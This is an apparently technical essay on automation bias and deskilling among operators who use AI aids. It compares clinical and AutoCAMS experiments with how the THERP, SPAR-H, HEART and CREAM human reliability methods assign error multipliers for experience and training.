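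The team compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after. Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they also had the tool for some of their other patients, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Their detection rate without AI fell by 6 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

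If that is a true loss of skill, it would lead to more errors even among doctors who defer no more often than before. If an expert kept deferring in 40% of cases but their unaided accuracy fell by about a fifth, from 90% to about 71%, their error rate when the advice is wrong would rise from 46% to 57%.

The study has no control group, though, so several other things could explain the drop. The centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period (1,382 in all), so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed between the two periods. The centres chose at random, by date of examination, which colonoscopies would use AI, so the doctors are unlikely to have kept easier patients for one kind of examination. But this random choice does not make the patients of early 2022 similar to those of the previous autumn.

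The results with AI add to the doubt. Doctors using the tool found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%), also below the earlier rate without it. Either the doctors had lost so much skill in three months that the tool could not make up for it, or something else made detection harder in that period. The second explanation seems at least as likely. Comparing detection rates over the same months at similar centres that had not introduced AI would help show which is right.

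Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to the tool's help and concentrated less when it was off. That would still harm patients, but it might disappear within days if the doctors went back to working alone, whereas lost skill would take longer to rebuild. The study ended too early to show whether the detection rate recovered or kept falling.

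The first AutoCAMS experiment was much smaller than the Polish study but had a control group, which the Polish study lacked. All 56 students managed faults by hand in the first 40-minute block. For the next three blocks, the control group continued by hand while the other students used an aid. In the fifth block, everyone worked by hand again, and the students who had used the aid diagnosed faults as accurately as before, and faster.

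The students whose aid had carried out the whole repair became slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range by hand during a fault, while students who had done this work themselves with the simpler aids improved considerably. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it came mostly from practice the first group had missed rather than skill they had forgotten. The first group got worse only at the work the aid had taken over, and they kept the diagnostic skill needed to refute wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues caution that such effects usually develop over months and years at work, so two hours with the aid may understate them.

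## Experience and training factors in human reliability methods

A safety assessment of a nuclear plant needs an error probability for every important human action, even those no one has measured. Analysts start with a basic error probability for the type of task and multiply it by numbers for performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as stress, poor procedures or inexperience. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), distinguish external factors such as noise from internal ones, which people bring to the job. Experience and training are internal factors, and most of the common methods include a number for them.

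The simplest arithmetic is in SPAR-H, a method developed for the NRC as a quicker alternative to THERP. The NRC's guide to it has five steps. The analyst decides whether the task is diagnosis, action or both, rates the performance shaping factors, calculates the modified probability, allows for dependence on earlier errors, and applies a minimum value. The third step is a multiplication:

error probability = basic error probability × factor 1 × factor 2 × … × factor 8

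The basic error probability is 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. Being a beginner multiplies the diagnosis error probability by 10, to 0.1, and high stress doubles that to 0.2.

Multiplying probabilities can produce impossible results, such as an error probability of 5. When three or more factors make performance worse, SPAR-H analysts therefore use another formula, in which *p* is the basic probability and *M* is the product of all the multipliers:

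error probability = *pM* ÷ (*p*(*M* − 1) + 1)

This multiplies the odds of an error, rather than its probability, by *M*. With *p* = 0.01 and *M* = 500, the resulting error probability is 0.83.

In HEART, which the British ergonomist Jerry Williams proposed in 1985, each condition has a maximum multiplier *E*, and the analyst also estimates what share of the full effect applies. The multiplier applied is 1 + (*E* − 1) × share. If a condition can at most triple the error rate and the analyst thinks half of that effect applies, the multiplier is 2.

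### What counts as inexperience

The fourth common method is CREAM, which Erik Hollnagel published in 1998. It has separate weights for observing, interpreting, planning and carrying out an action. The table shows how the four methods treat inexperience. The CREAM figures are the ones later users of the method usually quote.

| Method | Meaning of inexperience | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
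| THERP | Less than six months in the task, although licensed | 1 to 2 times a skilled operator's error probability, depending on stress and type of task | Mostly expert judgement |
| HEART | Newly qualified, as opposed to expert | Up to 3 | Published experiments, interpreted by experts |
| HEART (separate factor) | Unfamiliar with a situation that is new or rarely occurs | Up to 17 | Published experiments, interpreted by experts |
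| SPAR-H | Less than six months of relevant experience or training | 10 for diagnosis, 3 for action (0.5 for high experience) | THERP's values, adjusted by judgement |
| CREAM | Training and experience inadequate for the task | 2 for observing and carrying out, 5 for interpreting and planning (0.5 to 0.8 for high experience) | Mostly expert judgement |

None of these definitions includes whether the operator has seen an automated aid fail. Most concern task expertise and training in general, and "six months" measures time in the job, which could include any amount of experience with the aid.

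### Where the multipliers come from

In a 1980 draft of the THERP handbook, the NRC's contractors work through several cases. They acknowledge that the error probabilities in one case "were based on judgment" because no hard data were available.

Another case shows that other factors can outweigh experience. After a reactor shutdown at one plant, an operator had to switch the water supply to the steam generators by hand within minutes. The plant gave the job to a second operator who had no other duties and was not yet fully qualified. The handbook team estimated this junior operator's probability of failing to act within five minutes at 0.002, compared with 0.05 for the fully qualified operator watching the whole control room. The junior operator had a standing instruction, regularly talked through the procedure and had almost nothing to interpret.

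THERP also accounts for inexperience through dependence, the weight that corresponds to the deference rate. For a major coolant leak, the team assumed moderate dependence (a weight of 1/7) between the regular operator and the shift supervisor. They expected the third person in the room to be a novice or an auxiliary operator, and assumed high dependence (a weight of 1/2) on the other two. If each person's basic error probability is 0.1, the supervisor errs with probability 0.23 after the operator has failed, and the novice errs with probability 0.55 after both have failed. The novice is 2.4 times as likely to repeat the others' mistake, although all three have the same basic skill. These dependence levels were also judgements, and they concern colleagues instead of a machine, but they are close to the idea that novices defer more.

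Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, trace SPAR-H's numbers back to THERP. The original 1995 version rated experience and training separately:

| | Poor training | Good training |
|---|---|---|
| Low experience | 10 | 1 |
| High experience | 5 | 0.5 |

Training made a tenfold difference at either level of experience, but experience made only a twofold difference. The developers took the 10 and the 5 from THERP's multipliers for novice and skilled operators under a heavy task load. Those multipliers already include the effect of the load, and SPAR-H has a separate factor for stress, so an analyst who rates a beginner in a stressful event may count part of the stress twice. Boring and Blackman compare the current version with THERP and list only a doubling for THERP, against SPAR-H's 10 for diagnosis and 3 for action. The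 developers had used expert judgement to lower the multiplier for action from 10 to 3, because they thought 10 was too pessimistic.

The later versions also merged the experience and training ratings into one scale of low, nominal and high. By Boring and Blackman's comparison, "low" corresponds to the old category for low experience and poor training, and "high" to the one for high experience and good training. The old category for experienced people with poor training, which had a multiplier of 5, has no equivalent. Someone who has used an aid for ten years without any preparation for its failures belongs in that category.

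HEART is arguably the method best grounded in data. For *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) searched about 25,000 papers and abstracts for experiments with at least ten people per condition, participants representative of the working population, and usable error counts, and found 180 papers that qualified. For each of HEART's error-producing conditions, they examined how the results clustered and estimated the worst case, so the multipliers are deliberately high and not averages.

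HEART's reviewers kept 32 of its 38 original conditions unchanged, including inexperience, because new evidence supported them or none contradicted them. A multiplier could therefore stay unchanged even if nobody had tested it. The reviewers also raised the age multiplier for detection, recall and recognition tasks to 1.16 per decade. Over 30 years this compounds to 1.56, which would offset part of HEART's multiplier of 3 for inexperience when comparing a newly qualified 25-year-old with a 55-year-old expert.

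### Multipliers and measured ratios

In the five clinical studies that compared people with more and less expertise when both were given wrong advice, including the mammogram experiment, the less expert group made 1.25 to 1.56 times as many errors. SPAR-H's tenfold multiplier for diagnosis looks far too large beside those ratios, but part of the gap arises because error rates cannot exceed 100%. If an expert errs in half the cases, a novice cannot err more than twice as often.

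Odds ratios are a fairer comparison because they are close to multipliers when errors are rare. In the same five studies, the less expert group's odds of an error were 1.7 to 3.4 times as high. THERP's doubling and HEART's factor of 3 fall within that range. SPAR-H's factor of 10 and the twentyfold difference between its low and high levels are both well above it. But the studies mostly compared doctors at neighbouring levels of seniority, rather than experts with people in their first six months, so the difference could be larger at the extremes.

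SPAR-H's basic error probability of 0.01 is a bigger problem than its experience multiplier, because it describes ordinary diagnosis, in which the instruments help. SPAR-H estimates that a beginner misdiagnoses 10% of faults and a highly experienced operator 0.5%. But even the veteran radiologists erred more than half the time when the mammogram suggestions were wrong. No plausible experience multiplier turns 0.01 into an error rate for when the aid fails.

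SPAR-H also lets an analyst rate the displays as "missing or misleading", which multiplies the probability of a misdiagnosis by 50. The probability becomes 0.5 for an ordinary operator and 0.25 for a highly experienced one, within the range that experiments with wrong advice have found. The agreement is partly luck, because the developers took the 50 from THERP's estimate for a control that moves the opposite way from what people expect. Still, it suggests that an analyst should first treat a failed aid as a misleading display, and then consider the operator's experience.

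### When more experience should not lower the estimate

HEART's largest multiplier, 17, is for unfamiliarity with a rare situation, and it is hard to decide whom it fits. A veteran knows the job and the aid but may never have seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis, which is the kind of rare situation the factor describes. A newcomer who saw two such failures in practice last week is unfamiliar with nearly everything else. Analysts could reasonably disagree about which of them should get the multiplier.

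Under SPAR-H, the veteran's "high" rating would halve the estimated error probability. If the success loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model operates, years of trouble-free use would instead make errors more likely. The laboratory evidence for that loop is weak, so an analyst has little basis for a multiplier above 1. But the evidence that such use lowers the risk is no better, so it cannot justify a multiplier of 0.5. Dale Klein, then the NRC's chairman, made a similar point about whole plants in a 2009 speech that Kelly and Boring reproduce in their course: "An excellent record can sometimes invite complacency."

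The factors also treat very different kinds of training as the same. A half-hour talk about automation bias and an afternoon of practice with a faulty aid could both appear in an employee's file as completed training. Under SPAR-H's definitions, all 88 students in the second AutoCAMS experiment would be beginners with a multiplier of 10, although those who had encountered one false diagnosis were less than a quarter as likely to follow the next one.

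### Proposals for operators who use AI

Nobody appears to have published a proposal in 2025 or 2026 that sets a value for experience or training among operators who receive AI advice, though one may exist in an industry report. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) covers both human reliability assessment and AI, and cites work on human–autonomy collaboration aboard autonomous cargo ships and a version of CREAM modified for marine engineering. Yang and Park's 2026 update of THERP replaces some judgements with simulator data, but it concerns how one error leads to another, not operator experience.

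A useful proposal would need at least two separate ratings, one for how well the operator can do the task unaided and one for which failures of this aid the operator has encountered and when. Until someone provides those values, an analyst who wants to credit training has to work directly from the experiments.

### From counts to an error probability

In the AutoCAMS experiment, 9 of the 44 students who had not experienced an earlier failure followed the final false diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. Each student had one opportunity to err, so these proportions are the error rates.

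1. The error probability without exposure is 9 ÷ 44, or 20.5%. With exposure it is 2 ÷ 44, or 4.5%.
2. The risk ratio is 4.5 ÷ 20.5, or 0.22.
3. The interval comes from the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is √(1/2 − 1/44 + 1/9 − 1/44), or about 0.75. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives 0.05 to 0.97.
4. Multiplying the untrained rate of 20.5% by the ratio and by each end of the interval gives 4.5%, with a range from 1.0% to 19.8%.

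The standard error in the third step is large because the exposed group made only two errors, which gives the term 1/2. Testing more unexposed people would hardly narrow the interval.

To turn this into a rate of accidents or near misses, the analyst also needs to know how often the aid is wrong. Suppose it makes 1,000 diagnoses a year and 1% of them are wrong. Untrained users would follow about two of the ten wrong diagnoses each year. The best estimate for trained users is one every two years, but the data fit anything from one every ten years to two a year. Halving the aid's error rate would halve all of these figures, and engineers could verify that improvement with far more data than 11 human mistakes.

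The untrained rate is uncertain too. Nine errors in 44 opportunities are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 35%, and in another AutoCAMS experiment 74% of students followed a false diagnosis. Applying the training effect to that higher baseline requires choosing between a risk ratio and an odds ratio. The risk ratio of 0.22 predicts an error rate of 16% after training, while the odds ratio of 0.19, from the same counts, predicts 35%. The experiment cannot show which prediction is right, so the multiplier is safest where untrained people err about as often as the Berlin students did.

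### Credit after a month without practice

All these figures describe students tested within a single session, and the protection may have faded even in that time. For students who worked for about two hours between the failures, the risk ratio was 0.67, with an interval of 0.12 to 3.6. That result alone is not good evidence that any protection remained.

The table shows the multiplier after 30 days if the benefit began at the full 78% reduction and then faded at a steady rate. The three rates are invented because no one has measured the real rate.

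| Time for half the benefit to disappear | Multiplier after 30 days | Error probability, from 20.5% |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.96 | 19.6% |
| One month | 0.61 | 12.5% |
| Six months | 0.31 | 6.3% |

A cautious analyst would use a multiplier of 1, and so estimate that trained staff who have gone a month without practice follow wrong diagnoses about 20% of the time, as untrained staff do. Kelly and Boring's SPAR-H worksheets also use a multiplier of 1 for any factor rated "insufficient information." The analyst could then repeat the assessment with 0.61 and 0.22 to see whether the conclusion depends on the training. If the plant is acceptably safe only with 0.22, it needs another safeguard or a follow-up test of its own staff.

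Choosing 1 does not imply that the training is useless after a month. Safety cases commonly lean towards overestimating risk when the evidence is thin, because crediting training with a benefit it lacks could persuade managers to drop a second check that was actually preventing errors. Someone deciding whether to buy the course could reasonably use the best estimates instead, since an afternoon of practice costs little.

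### Separate credits for each kind of error

Failure-exposure training seems to protect only against the kind of failure people have practised, so an analyst should not apply one training multiplier to an aid that can both miss faults and misdiagnose them. For each kind of error, the table gives a cautious multiplier for the period shortly after training, taken from the upper end of the 95% interval, with the best estimate in brackets. A multiplier of 1 means no credit for training.

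| Training | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing on automation bias | 1 | 0.89 (0.67) |
| Practice in which the aid misses faults | 0.83 (0.23) | 1 |
| One earlier false diagnosis | 1 | 0.97 (0.22) |

The cautious multiplier of 0.83 applies only to the first fault that the aid misses at work, because the Berlin students without the practice had caught up by the second miss. Their omission rate at the first miss was 80%. The cautious multiplier lowers that rate to 66%, and the best estimate lowers it to 18%.

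Practice with faults that the automation misses gets no credit for reducing commission errors. There is no error rate for a comparable untrained group from which to calculate a multiplier above 1, although a critic could cite the experiment by Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell to argue for a penalty.

In the commission column, the briefing has the weakest best estimate but the strongest cautious credit. Cautious credits depend on precision as well as effectiveness, and the briefing's estimate is more precise because Skitka's students each had six opportunities to err and her groups made many more errors in total. An employer who chose the briefing over failure exposure because 0.89 is lower than 0.97 would be misreading the table.

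Task expertise can justify a separate credit for commission errors. The smallest advantage in the five clinical studies was a risk ratio of 0.80. That multiplier is defensible for specialists who have the contrary evidence in front of them, as on a scan, but not for those who would have to look for it elsewhere. For omission errors, Singh's comparison of pilots and non-pilots suggests that expertise helps, but one experiment is not enough to set a number, so the analyst should leave that multiplier at 1.
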